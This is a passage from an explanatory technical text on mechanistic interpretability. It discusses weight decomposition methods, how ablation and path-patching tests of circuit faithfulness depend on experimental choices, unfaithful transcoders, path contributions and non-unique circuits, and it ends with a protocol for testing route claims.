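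E[‖hW − hAB‖²]

where h is a vector of activations from a sample of text and the total number of nonzero entries in A and B has a fixed limit. It adjusts A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and repeats. It doesn't learn an importance for each input. To find a circuit, researchers rank the finished pieces by their estimated effect on a task, then test the highest-ranked ones by ablation.

For a single matrix, this factorization matched the prediction quality of trained replacements such as transcoders with less than 1% of the data. Errors add up when every matrix is replaced, and the loss was 3.90 after Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. Training the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as a model trained from the start with equally few weights. The factorization and this training together took 20.6 million tokens, while training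 the other model from the start took 2.9 billion. But after this extra training, the components no longer come only from GPT-2's own weights.

A version without data minimises ‖W − AB‖² instead, so it treats every input direction as equally important. With the nonzero entries limited to a quarter of the original number, its error in reproducing one GPT-2 matrix was 36.6%, compared with 41.5% for the version that used activations. The version that used activations still gave better predictions, because its few nonzero entries captured directions that real text uses. Yan and colleagues still found useful circuits among the pieces made without data, but choosing pieces for a task required running the model on examples.

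### Dependence on the objective and the data

The example at the start of the section has another reasonable split. One piece could contain both weights from x1, and the other both weights from x2. This split is better if only one input is nonzero at a time, because the network then needs only one of these pieces, whereas it would need both A and B. Both splits add up to the same matrix, so we can't tell from the weights alone which pieces are real. We also need to know the inputs, because causal importance is always relative to a set of inputs.

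A mechanism that matters only on text missing from the sample may look removable or never become a separate piece. This weakens the main reason for reading weights, which was that they cover inputs nobody has tried. Also, if two mechanisms are both active on every input, ablations give no reason to separate them. For example, SPD split the outgoing matrix of its toy network into 50 pieces, but many other sets of 50 would have worked equally well.

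The choice of objective can also affect which pieces a method finds. Penalties on importance and frequency only approximate simplicity, and Braun and colleagues say they have no general measure of it. Yan and colleagues warn that their pieces can change with the objective, the text sample, the random start and the limit on nonzero entries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also concedes that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that large networks have such mechanisms. However, SPD recovered known structure in toy models, and the number of pieces VPD uses stays steady when more are available. Both results count against the view that the pieces are purely products of the method.

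Decomposition may not remove interference either. Turner and colleagues expected virtual weights between learned pieces to have the same problem as those between transcoder features. Braun and colleagues note that superposition makes pieces interact in some cases where the interaction doesn't matter. Their graphs use gradients on one prompt to estimate how strongly pieces affect each other, so the graphs don't show the full non-linear calculation or give a fixed rule for other prompts.

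There have been few outside tests. Christensen and Smith worked independently of Goodfire, but they had contributed to the SPD software and discussed the project with its developers. Yan and colleagues tested VPD on a single GPT-2 matrix. The original version never matched the model's predictions closely enough to be included in their circuit comparison. A modified version did, but its circuits needed many more connections than those from their own method, Sparse Weight Decomposition. Counting connections favours their method, because an ordinary rank-one piece of this matrix has 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 connections. They were also testing a rival to their own work. Neither group decomposed a whole language model with VPD, and no independent repetition of the 67-million-parameter experiment is known.

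## Testing whether a route is a faithful explanation

Multiplying weights, pruning sparse models and splitting matrices all produce candidate routes. To show that a model uses one of these routes to do a task, researchers must change the model or its input and compare the result with what the route predicts. They use five main tests. A route can pass the easier ones without being a faithful explanation, and the result can depend on small details of the experiment.

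### From removing a route to predicting with it

The weakest test is to remove the route, which shows whether it is necessary for the task. But the route may be necessary for nearly everything the model does, like the super weight in Llama-7B, and then it doesn't explain any particular task. Removal is more informative when researchers also check its effect on other tasks.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested circuits in transformers that predict the next step of short logical proofs, which use either one rule or several combined. In one model, they removed the parts of each combined-proof circuit that were not in the matching single-rule circuits. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The result may not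 generalize, because in each of the other three models, accuracy on at least one kind of combined proof did not drop.

A harder test is to remove everything except the route, which shows whether the route is sufficient. A sufficient route may still work differently from the full model, as Drori's pruned circuits showed.

Path patching is more precise because it changes only the information a route carries. For example, it can test a route that GPT-2 small uses in the name task, where the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

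1. Run the model on this sentence and record the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with the same structure, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and record those activations too.
3. Run the original sentence again, but make the route carry the signal from the corrupted sentence. All other routes keep the original signal.
4. Measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes.

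A large change shows that the route carries information that differs between the two sentences, such as which name appears twice. The test can't detect information that the sentences share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A model usually has too many complete routes to test them all, so researchers often patch a single connection between two components or a component's whole output. Patching the whole output changes what every later component receives.

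Comparing the route with random routes of the same size shows whether its effect is unusual. This guards against choosing an attractive route after the fact, as may have happened with the boxed route in Weight-of-Thought. Sheng and Fu ranked single weights by their estimated effect on the loss and set the top 10,000 to zero. In 16 of 18 cases, this did more damage than zeroing random nonzero weights in the same matrices.

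However, the effects varied enormously in size. On one simple task, removing the top weights raised the loss by 1.22 in a sparse model but by only 0.00017 in a dense one. Both count as wins over removing 10,000 random weights, but that comparison is easy to beat because so few random weights rarely matter in models with about 416 million parameters. A harder comparison would use strong routes chosen for other tasks.

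The strongest of the five tests is to use the route to predict behavior of the full model on new inputs that other explanations wouldn't predict. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict an error on long nested lists that nobody had expected. But even perfect predictions can't distinguish between two algorithms that give the same output for every input. Two correct methods of long multiplication always give the same product, so finding out which one a model uses would require looking at the intermediate steps.

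### What replaces the missing part

Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Suppose a unit's activation is 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half. The output is the activation minus 8, so it is always 1 or 3.

- Setting the activation to zero gives an output of −8, which no ordinary input produces. Later layers may respond to it in ways they never normally would.
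- Using the average, 10, gives an output of 2. This removes only the difference between the two kinds of input.
- Using the activation from another input gives 1 or 3, so later layers receive a familiar value.

Zeroing therefore tests everything the unit supplies, including the constant part, whereas the other two replacements test only what varies.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices matter. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The differences included the replacement value, whether the studies changed whole components or single connections, and which token positions they changed.

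Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the name task. The original score was the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

score = 100 × (circuit's logit for the correct name − its logit for the other name) / (the same difference in the full model)

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Each of the following choices changed the score.

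- Ablating connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, raised it substantially. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. This version best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.
- Using activations from other sentences gave lower scores than using averages, at least when the researchers ablated whole components.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered the score.
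- Calculating the averages from more sentences raised it.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first, as in the example above, had higher scores than those that mention it second.

A score over 100% means that the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the full model's does, so the parts left out of the circuit must reduce that preference in the full model. Such a score isn't better than 100%.

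A circuit's faithfulness score can also depend on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Averaging first gives 4/5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 200% and 67%, which average 133%.

Averages can also hide failures on individual prompts. With the original procedure, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

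Some of this variation arises because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of learned in training. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing this connection's signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so that test leaves the connection out of the circuit. A test that zeroes the signal includes the connection, because zeroing destroys the position information.

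Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding programs on this transformer. The programs used, or approximated, activations from other inputs, but the "true" circuit was defined by setting activations to zero, so all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used a circuit definition that matched the programs' method and adapted two of the programs to score connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

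They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should ablate with zeros, while someone who takes that behavior for granted should ablate with averages. This is a reasonable way to choose the replacement value, but it doesn't help with choices such as the order of averaging, which are unrelated to the circuit's purpose.

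### When the model compensates

Removing an important route can also make it look unimportant, because other components may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it often happens in language models when one attention head is ablated. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of this problem by McGrath and colleagues.

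Suppose a route adds 4 to the correct answer's logit and a backup head normally adds 0.5. If the backup head adds 3.5 when the route is missing, removing the route lowers the logit from 4.5 to 3.5, a drop of only 1. If researchers hold the backup head at its normal output, removing the route lowers the logit to 0.5, a drop of 4 that matches the route's full contribution.

Both results are correct. The effect of 1 matters for deleting the route, and the contribution of 4 matters for explaining the intact model.

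### Graphs traced on one prompt

Every route in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues carried a signal on the prompt being studied, whereas a route read from weights may carry none. A graph can still be unfaithful to the original model, because it describes a replacement model that uses transcoders in place of the MLP layers.

The replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, but only because Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms for its errors. They therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

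They also made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A claim about two neighbouring features in a graph is therefore more reliable than one about a long route.

Cross-layer transcoders can also shorten routes. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model with a separate transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other across several layers. In the cross-layer version, the Copenhagen features all appear in the first layer, and the graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model contains the interaction, the simpler graph is unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same kind of error in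 a toy model of Boolean logic whose mechanism is known. The transcoders could replace its circuit of many steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the right outputs.

### Right outputs by the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that the problem can arise even in a single layer. Its model outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU units per number, as in the earlier absolute-value example. A transcoder trained on ordinary data learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder memorised this input by learning an extra feature, absent from the original model, that recognises the input and produces the whole answer at once.

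It did so because training rewards transcoders for using few active features. The correct mechanism needs three active features for the repeated input, while the memorised mechanism needs only one.

A small change to the input reveals the difference. Suppose the memorised feature computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated input it gives the correct outputs, 1, 1 and 1. If x2 drops to 0.5, the correct outputs are 1, 0.5 and 1, but this feature gives 0.5 for all three. The change in x2 has altered the first output, which should depend only on x1.

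Olah therefore added a penalty for when the transcoder's outputs respond differently from the model's to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly off. He doesn't expect an exact match to be the right goal in real models, because overlapping features blur the responses that the transcoder would have to copy. He describes the work as very preliminary, but the toy model shows that good predictions on the training data don't guarantee the right mechanism.

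### Critical paths that were never active

Similar problems arise when researchers look for routes in the original network by pruning it. Much of this work concerns "critical paths" in image classifiers. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes paths specific to a single class and reports that such a path, separated from the rest of the network, works as a much smaller network for that class. Other researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons that preserves the network's response to a given image.

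Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, object that such a group may have had nothing to do with the original response. Take a network in which the input x is 1:

u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(x)

p = ReLU(2u), q = ReLU(2v − 2u)

y = p + q

In the full network, p is 2 and q is 0, so the output of 2 comes entirely through u and p. If we delete u, p becomes 0 and q becomes 2. The output is still 2, so the route through v and q passes the sufficiency test even though it adds nothing in the full network.

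To show that pruning allows such solutions, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad program. At each step, it removed the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect and left inactive neurons alone. They ran it on the image classifier VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the full network.

This figure shows what the pruning objective permits, not what published methods usually do. In one such method, Distillation Guided Routing, each neuron has an adjustable gate, and the share was about 8% when all the gates started fully open. When the gates started at random values, the selected neurons differed much more from those active in the full network.

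Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the network's output. One of their scores multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it, so an inactive neuron always scores zero. They also generated images that most strongly activate each selected pathway. For a photograph of figs, the images for pathways chosen by contribution showed figs, while most of those for pathways chosen by pruning showed nothing related to the photograph.

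Scoring every inactive neuron as zero can still hide part of the mechanism. In the example, q is inactive because u inhibits it. Without that inhibition, q would add 2 to the output, but q's score of zero doesn't show this.

### Adding up every path

Liu and colleagues calculate contributions for complete paths without removing anything. Their method starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real one. For each small step, it multiplies the rates of change along the path, and then it adds up the results:

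contribution = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) × … × (∂A₁/∂A₀) × (∂A₀/∂α) dα

A₀ is the path's input, A_L is its output, and the other A's are the units in between. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

In a plain ReLU network, each rate of change is either the weight or, when the unit is off, zero. The formula then reduces to

contribution = route strength × change in input × share of the steps on which every unit along the path is active

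For example, if the output is 3 × ReLU(4x − 1) and x goes from 0 to 1, the route has a strength of 12 and is active for 75% of the steps. Its contribution is 12 × 1 × 0.75 = 9, which equals the change in the output. A strong route contributes nothing if its units are never all active together.

The contributions of all paths add up to the total change in output, but the effects of removing paths one at a time generally don't. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes d = a + b − a × b, where each input affects the output both directly and through the product. When a and b are both 1 and the baseline is zero, the output is 1 and the results are as follows.

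| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b, directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The product needs both of its paths, so removing either one eliminates the whole product, and keeping only one produces none of it. The contribution divides the product's effect equally between the two paths.

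Liu and colleagues applied the method to handwritten-digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 units. In one classifier, a first-layer neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed very little to the score for "3", because its 16,384 paths to that score had large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Such cancellation was common. Across the first layer, the ratio of total to net contribution was about three times as high for paths as for single connections.

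They also report that less than 0.1% of the paths can account for half of the output, compared with about 1% of connections and nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths, which is true as a proportion. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths to each output, so 0.1% is about 1.6 million paths, whereas 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons, and no single path comes close to explaining this classifier.

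Coarser routes can work better. In a model of the mouse retina, grouping units by cell type left 256 paths to each output cell. At one moment in a film, the sum of only three paths had a correlation of 0.95 with the pattern of light the cell was responding to.

Liu and colleagues patched each of the 100 strongest paths through the digit neuron while randomly setting other neurons to their baseline values. The contributions closely followed the measured effects of patching across about 3,000 such combinations.

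The results still depend on the baseline. On a few images, changing it from black to grey reversed the signs of nearly all the top paths. The neuron's activation on these images was between its activations on the two baselines. The method is also hard to apply to single neurons in large models. Storing the rates of change between just two layers of GPT-2 small would take about 2.5 terabytes.

### Comparing circuits between two models

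Researchers also ask whether two models use the same circuit, and Sheng and Fu show how easily the answer can change. They compared a dense transformer with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They selected the ten highest-scoring parts in each model and calculated the overlap by dividing the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across both sets. If the sets share eight parts, for example, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

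| Parts compared | Overlap | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with the most connections in the circuit | 0.666 | 0.028 with ties broken at random |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 by chance |
| Heads ranked by a separate score for weights | 0.00585 | 0.00534 by chance |
| Single weights ranked by the same score | 0 | 0 by chance |

In the first result, the models appear to share most of their important heads, largely because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the program ranked those by their order in a list. If 100 heads are tied in both models, this rule picks the same ten in each. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap almost disappeared, although the circuits and scores hadn't changed.

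The selected heads were among the most important more often than expected by chance. Sheng and Fu ablated every head separately and identified the 100 with the largest effects on each of nine tasks. Of the 90 selections (ten heads for each task), 31 in the dense model and 46 in the sparse one were in the top 100 for their task, compared with about nine expected by chance. Most of the dense model's selections were still outside the top 100.

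The zero in the last row doesn't show that the two models rely on unusually different weights, because almost any two models would share none of their top ten. Each model has about 403 million weights in the matrices that Sheng and Fu scored. If we chose ten at random from each model, the expected number of shared positions would be 10 × 10 / 403 million, or about one in four million. Sheng and Fu's own baseline, which favours matrices with high scores, also gave zero, so even one shared weight would have been striking.

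A further problem with comparing positions is that two hidden units can trade places, along with all their weights, without changing what the network computes. Two models could therefore use the same mechanism and still have no strong weights in the same positions. A better comparison would first match units by what they do, or compare much larger sets.

High overlap can be just as uninformative. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same model twice, groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size from the 75%-sparse model had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77.

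Some conclusions were more stable. Different ways of extracting a circuit gave the same ranking of training conditions by circuit size. This agreement is useful for studying training, but two circuits of the same size can contain completely different parts.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even perfect experiments might not identify a single circuit, because a model may contain more than one. Suppose a network has to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, with each input either 0 or 1. It computes

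A = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

B = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

and answers yes if A + B is above 0.5. A adds the inputs and corrects the sum when both are on, while B takes the difference between them. Either half is sufficient by itself, since both give 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Neither is necessary, because the other half still gives the right answer. The network therefore contains two circuits with no hidden units in common, which use different algorithms for the same task.

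The outputs on the original four inputs don't favour either explanation, but new inputs can show that both are incomplete. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, A is 1 and B is 0, and the network outputs yes although B alone would give no. With inputs of 2 and 0, A is 0 and B is 2, and the network outputs yes although A alone would give no.

More than one route may explain the same behavior, a problem called non-uniqueness or non-identifiability. Sheng and Fu cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who treat interpretability as a form of statistical inference in which several hypotheses may fit the same evidence. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who searched for circuits with little overlap and argue that a language model can have several faithful circuits for one task. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to a result in parallel, so they consider it too narrow to test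 only whether a mechanism is strictly necessary.

People can also describe one mechanism in several ways. This may be part of the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and better ablations alone can't settle that part.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Olah distinguishes transcoders that capture the wrong mechanism from those that capture the right one in a needlessly complicated form. He considers the first failure far more serious, because an awkward but true description still teaches people something about the model. Different descriptions may also agree at a coarser level. According to Sheng and Fu, earlier work found that algorithms and types of component can stay the same during training even when the particular heads change.

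The reply is adequate when people want to predict the model's answers or get a general idea of how it works. In the example, A and B both describe something the network really does, and either one predicts its answers on ordinary inputs. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to know about both. Non-uniqueness therefore undermines the claim that a route is the only way the model does the task, but not the claim that it is one way.

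### A protocol for claims about strong routes

Suppose someone claims that "this strong route is how the model does the task". The following steps would test the claim.

1. Before running any tests, write down the task, the range of inputs and the rule that selects the route.
2. Measure the route's contribution on those inputs, and look for other routes that cancel it.
3. Remove the route using at least two replacement values, such as averages and activations from other inputs. Check other tasks as well. Repeat the test with later components held at their normal values to detect self-repair.
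4. Compare the effect with those of random routes matched by size, layer and number of nonzero weights, and with strong routes chosen for other tasks. Report the size of the effect as well as its rank.
5. Keep only the route, and check that its parts behave as they do in the full model. Then search for the most damaging combination of changes to everything outside the route.
6. Use path patching to check that the route carries the information it is supposed to carry.
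7. Predict a surprising success or failure on new inputs, and test the prediction on the full model. Report results for individual inputs as well as the average.
8. Search for a different route that passes the same tests. If there is one, change the claim to "this route is one way the model does the task".
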